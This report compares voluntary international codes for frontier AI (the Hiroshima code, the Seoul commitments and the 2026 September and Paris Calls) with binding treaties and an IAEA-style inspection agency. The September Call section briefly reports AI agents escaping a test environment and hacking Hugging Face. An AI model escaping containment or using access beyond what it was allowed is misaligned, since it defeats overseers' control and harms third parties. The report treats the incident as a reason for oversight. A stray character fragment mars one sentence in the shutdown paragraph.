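# International codes of conduct for advanced AI, compared with treaties and an inspection agency

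## What codes of conduct, treaties and agencies are

An international code of conduct for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of written promises about how AI developers or their governments will behave. No court or treaty body can enforce it. The main code for advanced AI goes back to 31 May 2023, when European and American officials announced at a Trade and Technology Council meeting in Luleå, Sweden, that they would draft one together. The European Union and the United States had set up the council two years earlier to ease trade friction. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission vice-president for digital policy, expected a draft within weeks and promised "very, very soon a final proposal for industry to commit to voluntarily", according to The Independent's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, spoke of codes "open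 to all like-minded countries".

The voluntary code was meant to take effect sooner than the AI Act, a binding law that the EU was still negotiating. Vestager thought the Act's rules would take two to three years to apply even if all went well, while the technology changed "by the month". Blinken said that new technologies nearly always arrive before governments have worked out how to legislate for them. Vestager suggested that the code could include external audits and watermarks, which let people recognise AI-generated material, as reported in The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023).

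Diplomats call governments "like-minded" when they already share enough interests and values to agree on rules quickly. Vestager named Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and India as hoped-for partners. She did not name China, and The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* described a Western fear that China would set the world's standards if democracies failed to act together.

The code then moved to the G7, the group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the EU also takes part. The AI section of the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), issued in Luleå, does not mention a code. It refers instead to the Hiroshima AI process, which the G7 had started at its summit twelve days before. The law firm Covington reported that the US and EU planned to present a finished code to the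 G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal, but according to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the Commission worked on the text with its G7 partners. On 7 September 2023 the G7 digital ministers committed to developing a code, and on 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the result. The code was still meant as a stopgap. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks developers to follow its eleven actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

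### Code, treaty, agency

Codes of conduct are soft law, the lawyers' term for written international commitments that the parties expect one another to keep but that, unlike treaties, are not legally binding. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as an agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law".

Two things follow from that definition which matter a good deal for AI. One is that joining a treaty usually takes two steps. A state signs, and later ratifies, which means that it formally consents to be bound, often after a vote at home. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty of 1972 that bans germ and toxin weapons, has 189 parties and four countries that have signed without ratifying, by the count in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. (For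 a code, "signatory" simply means a state or company that has endorsed it.)

Private firms build most advanced AI, but companies cannot be parties to a treaty. A firm can endorse the Hiroshima code directly, whereas a treaty binds it only through the law of the state where it operates. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to take whatever national measures are needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory.

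An agency is a standing international body with its own staff and powers, such as the power to inspect. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* dates it to 1957 and lists its organs as a General Conference, a Board of Governors and a Secretariat. The Secretariat had some 2,500 staff from more than 100 countries in 2015, according to the United Nations. The comparison with AI is as old as the code. In the spring of 2023, three founders of the AI company OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability.

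### Three scales of legalization

"Binding" and "voluntary" are blunt labels. Some treaties ask for almost nothing definite, and some voluntary texts are very exact. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, replaced the either-or with three scales:

- Obligation: how far a rule legally binds those who accept it.
- Precision: how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
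- Delegation: how far the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) calls an arrangement "hard" when its obligations are binding and precise and a third party has suitable authority over them. An arrangement becomes softer as any of these three features weakens. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

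The scales don't measure how strict a rule is or whether anyone obeys it. A non-binding declaration can match a treaty's content word for word. A more precise rule is also not necessarily stricter. Abbott and colleagues give the example of a driver who normally does 50 miles an hour. An instruction to "drive slowly" may slow that driver down, but a speed limit of 55 will not.

They did not rate the Biological Weapons Convention or the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Hiroshima code came 23 years after their article. Their indicators, applied to the three texts, give roughly this:

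| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, as adopted in 2023 | Low | Low | Close to none |
| Biological Weapons Convention | High | Middling | Low |
| NPT with the IAEA | High | High on acquiring weapons, low on disarmament | Substantial for checking, low for settling disputes |

**Obligation.** Abbott and colleagues rank obligations on a scale from unconditional duties, through duties with escape clauses and exhortations, down to recommendations and expressly non-binding texts. The Hiroshima code sits near the bottom. It offers "voluntary guidance" and mostly describes what organizations "should" do or are "encouraged" to do. In places it says "organizations commit", but a company that ignores the code does not breach international law. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, undertake never under any circumstances to develop, produce,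 stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Under UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.

A party can still withdraw from either treaty if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events.

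Even if a state can leave a treaty, it is bound while it remains a party. Other states injured by its breach can claim reparation and take proportionate countermeasures, whereas under a non-binding text they can complain and apply political pressure. Parties to a treaty must also argue from its text and exceptions, because self-interest alone no longer counts as a legitimate justification. Abbott and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet shown how much difference binding status makes in practice, especially where no strong third party is involved. As indirect evidence that it makes some difference, they noted that states take great care over whether the texts they agree to are binding.

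**Precision.** Under the Hiroshima code, developers should take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, but the code specifies no test that a model must pass and no level of risk that would bar its release. One of its more concrete provisions calls for a transparency report on every "significant" new release, but developers decide which releases are significant. The NPT is far more exact in places. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it sets deadlines for agreeing on inspections. But Abbott and colleagues cite Article VI, under which the parties must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, as an example of a vague commitment.

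The Biological Weapons Convention clearly bans biological weapons, but it also protects the exchange of biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory breaks the rule can depend on what its work is for.

Vague rules do less harm where a court or regulator can settle their meaning case by case, as American courts have done with the broad wording of US antitrust law. Internationally, there is often no such body, so the parties interpret vague rules in their own favour. The Hiroshima code is vulnerable to this because its wording is vague and it delegates hardly any authority.

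**Delegation.** Abbott and colleagues split this scale in two. The scale for disputes runs from political bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts. The scale for making and carrying out rules runs from a forum for talks, through monitoring and publicity, to binding regulations with central enforcement. The G7 governments delegated very little on either scale when they adopted their code. They promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools in consultation with others, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies.

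The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Parties that suspect a breach can consult one another or ask the Security Council to investigate. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini saying in August 2026 that a solid institutional framework is something the convention "doesn't have at the moment". A working group whose agenda includes verification, meaning checks by someone other than the party concerned, holds its last session on 7–11 December 2026 and will report to a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*.

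The NPT goes much further. Its Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of declarations, measurements and inspections, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. By the IAEA's count, 182 of these states had the required agreements in force by May 2023 and four did not. The treaty gives the agency the job of checking compliance, but it creates no court and lists no penalties.

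### Why a treaty and an agency are separate choices

An "AI treaty" and an "IAEA for AI" are separate proposals, though people often speak of them as one. In the nuclear case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) creates the duty and the IAEA checks compliance with it. The IAEA had existed for eleven years when the NPT opened for signature, and it is not a party to the treaty.

A treaty can oblige states to accept inspections by an agency. The IAEA can apply safeguards at a member state's request without the NPT, but the treaty made accepting them a duty for states that renounce nuclear weapons. Article III does not place this duty on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the agency cannot use the treaty to require safeguards there. An AI agency without a treaty could likewise inspect those who invited it, but would have no right to insist on visiting anyone else.

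The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, imposes a binding duty but has no agency to supervise it. A non-binding text can still have a supervising body. Abbott and colleagues cite Agenda 21, the detailed environmental programme that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The governments plainly intended it not to bind, yet they gave UN bodies the work of carrying it out. A voluntary AI code could therefore have a well-staffed monitoring office, and an AI treaty could have nobody checking compliance.

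### What the rules would cover, and who might defy them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as models improve, so the term is hard to define in a rule. The Hiroshima code covers "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". Foundation models are trained on large amounts of data for many different tasks, and generative AI systems produce text, images or other content. The code gives no numerical threshold that a developer could use to tell whether a particular model is covered.

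Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted either in chips or in arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule can set a threshold at a figure like this and apply only above it. The developer can calculate the total before training starts, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. However, compute is only a stand-in for capability, and better methods can get more out of the same number of operations.

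Open-weight models complicate any rule about who may use which AI models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot then recall the copies or monitor how people use them on their own machines. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should guard their weights against theft and "unsanctioned release", but this does not cover deliberate publication.

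"Rogue actor" is a loose term that covers, among others, signatories that break their word and states or companies that refuse the rules from the start. A company would be the first kind if it endorsed the Hiroshima code and then released a major new model without a transparency report. A government would be the second kind if it let its firms train frontier models and joined neither code nor treaty. It would have broken no promise, and a treaty would not bind it, because treaties bind only the states that ratify them.

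No one would invite criminal or terrorist groups to sign a code or treaty. Such a group might download an open-weight model and use it to help make a biological weapon. The Hiroshima code lists the danger that AI could lower the barriers to such weapons for "non-state actors". International promises affect these groups only indirectly, through how states police their own territory and what developers do before they release a model.

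## What the existing AI codes promise and who has signed them

Governments have sponsored three more texts on frontier AI since the Hiroshima code, none of them legally binding. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A group of political leaders issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, and governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The three texts contain different promises, and only the Seoul commitments came with a deadline.

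### The Hiroshima code (October 2023)

The Hiroshima code is for organizations that develop advanced AI, whether companies, universities, charities or public bodies. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, lists the code's eleven actions. With details from the full text in the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, they come to this:

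1. Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
2. Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish reports on what significant new systems can and cannot do.
4. Share information about risks with other developers and public authorities.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Protect model weights, servers and data from intruders and insiders.
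7. Help people recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks.
8. Fund and carry out safety research.
9. Put AI to work on global challenges.
10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect privacy and copyright.

Under the first action, which contains most of the safety content, developers should test their systems at several points for risks ranging from chemical weapons and hacking to models that copy themselves. Organizations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", so a company that studied whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon would have kept that promise whatever it found. Developers also commit to work with others on measures against these risks.

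The provision closest to a ban is that organizations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Each developer decides for itself which risks are substantial. Some form of the word "appropriate" occurs about thirty times in the text.

The G7 code has no deadline and no penalty. The G7 followed up on its promise of monitoring tools by letting developers file voluntary reports through the OECD from February 2025. By 4 May 2026, 25 organizations had done so.

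The G7 governments and the EU support the code, and in May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for countries that support the wider Hiroshima process. By 16 March 2026 the group had 66 member countries and regions. Countries declare their support by joining, but developers are still the ones expected to carry out the eleven actions. A separate Partners' Community had 38 member organizations by the same date, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. CAIDP is also a member, but it has told the G7 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights".

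### The Seoul commitments (May 2024)

The promises made in Seoul came only from companies. The British and South Korean governments, which co-hosted the summit, announced them on its opening day, 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

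The main promise was to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it will handle severe risks from its models. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, a signatory has to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a risk is unacceptable, and explain how it will keep its models from crossing them. The promise is more exact than anything in the Hiroshima code, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. It also had a deadline, the next AI summit, in France in February 2025.

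In the strongest commitment, made in Seoul, the firms agreed, in the UK government's words, to "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Under the Hiroshima code, developers merely "should not" build or release dangerous systems, whereas the companies made the Seoul commitment themselves. However, each company sets its own risk thresholds, which determine how much the commitment requires. Suppose two companies find that their models give a novice the same modest help with making a pathogen. If one has set its threshold at any measurable help, it must hold its model back, while the other can set its threshold at enough help for the novice to succeed and release its model without breaking the commitment.

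The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. A model that is less capable than the leading models of its time may therefore not be covered, even if it is more capable than any model on the market in 2024.

Signatories promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, but no outside body is responsible for checking, and companies that fall short face no penalty. More firms have joined since 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to 7 February 2025, and the Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20 organizations, with the chip designer NVIDIA among the newcomers.

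### The September Call (2026)

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models during the UN General Assembly in New York. A series of incidents had alarmed governments that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

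In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They want governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise. They also want UN member states to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI.

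The Call asks for mandatory testing, which is stronger wording than anything in the Hiroshima code. But its signatories were presidents, ministers and the head of the European Commission, and no company signed. The leaders called for testing without promising to require it. Canada or Germany could pass a law making testing compulsory for developers on its territory, but the Call does not commit either country to do so. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) similarly notes that the statement is not binding and sets up no agency, capability thresholds or testing regime. The Call also sets no deadline.

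Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the US could act immediately by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

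The 22 names on the original list represent the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

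France has not signed the September Call. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentions its absence in the headline, and Stanciuc also lists the US, China, the UK, Japan and India as absent. The confusion over whether France signed may come from the Paris Call, whose signatories cite the September Call as groundwork for their own text. The September Call remains open to other leaders.

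### The Paris Call (November 2026)

Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency presented it as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response. That claim is somewhat overstated, because sixteen companies had already signed commitments in Seoul. The Paris Call was new in that governments and developers made promises in the same document.

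The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published in full by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), has three parts: evaluation, accountability and information sharing. Its commitments vary widely in strength, depending on the verb used.

**Shutdown.** Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". This is one of the firmest promises in the text, and it applies even while a company is training a model or using it only in-house. A developer must be able to stop a model, but the text doesn't specify any event that would require it to do so. Theिन्words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models on other people's machines. For those copies, developers only "acknowledge the risk" that users will remove a model's safeguards.

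**Safety standards.** The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". A developer has nothing to comply with where national authorities have neither set nor recognised any such standards.

Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They don't say who decides which findings are sensitive. The repository "could encompass" test results and methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses.

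**Incidents and whistleblowers.** Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels for company employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is one of the more testable promises in the text, because an outsider could later check whether such a channel exists. The signatories are more tentative about incident reports. They see value in sharing information about serious cyber and control incidents, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

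**Liability.** Policy makers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. They do not undertake to pass any.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. The declaration also assigns nobody to monitor compliance. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks means of enforcement. It also observes that the signatories had not agreed on any shared limits on risk.

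The official versions of the Paris Call differ. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch text, the participants stress the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification". The word appears in the preamble, so no specific promise depends on it, but it is the only item in the list that implies someone checking on the signatories.

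The lists of signatories conflict too. The Canadian page gives these for the first day:

- **States (6):** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies (10):** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society (4):** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

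The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI. The nine states on it are the nine whose leaders took part in the meeting, so the government probably mistook attendance for signature. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that leaders of eight countries joined Macron for the talks and that six states signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but the US did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and the EU had no official representative at the talks. The Call is still open to new signatories.

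Five of the six states that signed the Paris Call had already signed the September Call, and France is the sixth. Canada is the only G7 country that has backed both calls and the Hiroshima code. Five of the companies that signed in Paris had already made the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other five were not among the original sixteen companies in Seoul. They include Hugging Face, which had been hacked by another Paris signatory's agents.

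### Has the wording on independent testing tightened?

All four texts deal with testing by outsiders, so this promise shows whether the language has grown firmer over three years.

| Text | Who should act | Wording on outside testing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Developers | "independent external testing measures", alongside internal ones | "in particular before deployment" |
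| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | Consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" | As part of risk assessment, including before deployment |
| September Call, 2026 | Companies, none of which signed | "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Before deployment, at least for the testing |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Developers that signed | Support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | None stated |

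The wording on outside evaluation became much firmer in September 2026, then loosened again in November. In September, leaders dropped the usual qualifiers and added that evaluators must have "sufficient access to assess risks". Access matters because a tester who can only type questions into a finished product may miss a good deal. The text that developers signed in Paris in November restored the qualifiers. Under it, outside evaluation should be appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets some evaluators in could read that last phrase as permission to change nothing.

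If a developer releases a powerful model and invites independent testers a month later, it has ignored the Hiroshima guidance, which stresses tests before deployment, and has not done what the September leaders asked. It may still have complied with the Seoul commitments, provided that it assessed the risks itself before release, because they commit a company to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its risk assessments. It can also argue that it has kept its promise under the Paris Call, unless the authorities in its country have set a standard that requires earlier tests.

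The Paris text is firmer on other points. It has a clause on shutting a model down, which neither the Hiroshima code nor the September Call has. Whether commitments have become firmer over time therefore depends on which promise one compares. On testing before release, the companies that signed in Paris accepted less than governments had asked of them in September.

### The American objection and the case for broad wording

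Under President Biden the United States helped to adopt the Hiroshima code. The Trump administration is more sceptical of such texts. Martin and Kelly, in *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, quote the White House plan of July 2025, which criticises international bodies for "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'". The plan names the UN, the OECD and the G7 among the bodies working on AI, so its criticism could well apply to the Hiroshima code.

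The administration objected not only that such codes are vague, but also that they promote cultural agendas at odds with American values and that Chinese companies had influenced some international efforts. It wants approaches to governance that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Martin and Kelly, two American law professors, think this stance undermines the first attempts at global AI governance.

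Much of the wording above is vague, as critics say, but that complaint is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the codes are burdensome. A more precise code would name the tests a model must pass and the level of risk at which a developer must stop, which would make it much more like regulation. The two complaints are compatible only if a rule can be both precise and undemanding. The Seoul deadline is a fair example of such a rule, since it required each company to publish one document by a known date and left the contents largely to the company.

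The codes are deliberately broad. The Hiroshima code describes itself as a "living document" with a "non-exhaustive" list of actions, because the technology was expected to change too fast for any fixed list. It also says that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches", which lets the EU apply the actions through legislation and Japan through guidance. The code has to suit both a university laboratory and a company with thousands of engineers, so it ties what each should do to the risk involved.

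Another argument for codes is diplomatic. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, attributed the decision to sign the September Call partly to the need for practical ways to "build common ground and involve more countries". After the Paris talks, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, considered it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies had joined a voluntary text despite their countries' different approaches to regulation.

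The record since then gives the diplomatic argument only weak support. The Seoul commitments were the most exact of the four, requiring a specific document by a specific date, and Google, Meta and a Chinese developer signed them. None of these companies signed the Paris Call, which had softer terms on testing. Politics had changed in between, above all in Washington, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. But it suggests that loose wording alone won't bring in those who have other reasons to stay out.

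## Starting with like-minded states or with everyone

In 2023, Blinken offered codes "open to all like-minded countries." His approach assumed that a few governments with similar interests can agree faster than the UN's 193 members, and on more demanding rules. It also assumed that these governments already have most of the advanced chips and the leading companies, and that other countries will join once the rules exist. If all of that holds, inviting everyone at the start only wastes time. Critics answer that a code written without China leaves out a leading developer, encourages China to found a rival group, and has little standing in countries that had no part in the drafting.

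### Speed and depth

Small groups of states can agree on demanding terms more easily than large ones. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a demanding clause, and a single refusal blocks it. The chance that seven governments all accept is 0.95^7, or about 70%. For 193 governments it is 0.95^193, or about 1 in 20,000. Real governments influence one another, and negotiators usually soften a clause before giving it up, so these figures only illustrate why large groups tend to end up with slow talks or weak texts.

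The G7 moved faster than the UN. It started the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and had a code by the end of October. The UN's members promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2024, and it first met in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting.

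The record on depth doesn't. The Hiroshima code came from a small group of close allies and is vague almost throughout. The firmest words on testing appear in the September Call, and its signatories include Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Singapore, a much more mixed company than the G7. (Those leaders were asking companies to act, which is easier than binding themselves.)

A group that decides by consensus can adopt only what its least willing member will accept, and in the G7 that member is now the United States. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The EU has a binding AI Act, although it has postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. A G7 code that requires official approval before release seems unlikely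 while the United States holds its current position. When the G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains, France, in June 2026, they adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process.

### Who holds the chips

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions. The panel's first report, in July 2026, put the United States at roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China at roughly 15%, and all other countries together at roughly 10%.

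A small group of states holds most of the compute if the US belongs to it. The G7 and the EU together must have between 75% and 85% of it. The 20 countries behind the September Call have at most about 10%, and so do the six states that signed the Paris Call, though American companies also signed the Paris Call and extended its reach.

The same figures complicate the case for starting with like-minded states. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the compute, more than the G7. If the aim is to cover the most compute with the fewest parties, the obvious group to start with is these two rivals.

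Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a stronger version of the argument from the chip supply chain. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that controls nuclear exports, deals with goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. On this view, a few governments could supervise frontier AI by watching five to ten very large companies. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made giant data centres less necessary.

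A large share of the world's chips also matters less than it seems to. Training a frontier model takes only enough compute for one training run, and 15% of the compute in the largest machines may well be enough for several. Chinese developers also publish many of their models openly. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed meeting of experts in July 2026, where speakers noted that several firms were turning to Chinese models because American ones were harder to get or too expensive. A company in Germany could therefore build its product on a Chinese open-weight model that no signatory of any Western code had tested, and whose developer had never made the code's promises about testing before release.

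### The coalition proposed at Évian

On 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders had a closed-door lunch with about a dozen technology executives. According to Constantin (2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*), Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the lunch to propose a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models and on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The Indian Express reported that he also wanted them to trade chips and critical components among themselves and exclude China.

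Sam Altman of OpenAI instead asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give governments a place to cooperate. He added that democratic governments, rather than AI companies, should decide how to govern the technology. Amodei's coalition is largely defined by its membership, whereas countries outside Altman's forum, including China, could also adopt its testing standards. The two ideas may still be closer than they sound. According to InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026), Altman and Hassabis both wanted the United States to lead the standards body and the testing forum, and Beijing would be slow to accept such a forum's judgments as impartial.

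It was a very bad time for a pitch about American leadership. The week before, the US government had cited national security and barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to cut off every customer (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

The other governments' replies reflected this. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the US could lead a coalition. But on the way to the summit he had said that the Anthropic episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and earlier in June Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Emmanuel Macron as saying that the decision had "clarified the stakes", since one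 government could simply "turn off the switch". Macron expected democracies to set up a platform for common standards within months. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, argued that democracies needed access to the models to protect their critical infrastructure. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other nations access to advanced American models, but they made no binding commitments.

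These accounts need some care because the proposal reached the press through two anonymous sources, and the claim that other leaders accepted an American lead comes from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Nusca also points out that all three companies would welcome stability while they sell their products to G7 governments. Still, Macron's and Carney's worries are on the record, and they concern the United States at least as much as China. Governments that agree about democracy can have quite different interests when one of them controls the models the others use.

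### Pax Silica

The United States has meanwhile built its own coalition around trade. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, which are metals needed for many electronic parts. Its founding declaration is non-binding. At a second summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026, ten partners joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen other countries took part as affiliates.

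A wider group, the United States and 34 other nations, signed the summit's main text on AI, a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Tanner and colleagues describe it as committing them to a "pro-growth approach". The initiative's practical work so far concerns shipping. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The projects are to produce a system that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs. The first trial is to take place in Panama's ports.

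Ten new partners joined Pax Silica at one summit, which is good evidence that countries will join a small group later if they expect to benefit. It is weaker evidence that they would join a safety code, because they would have to accept burdens, while Pax Silica's members have mostly had to support trade and growth. According to participants in the July meeting, many of the signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Several participants also wondered what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap.

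A chip registry could one day be useful for safety, because a government can't enforce a rule about compute without knowing where the chips are. The plans for Panama don't give the system that purpose.

### China's organization and the UN's forum

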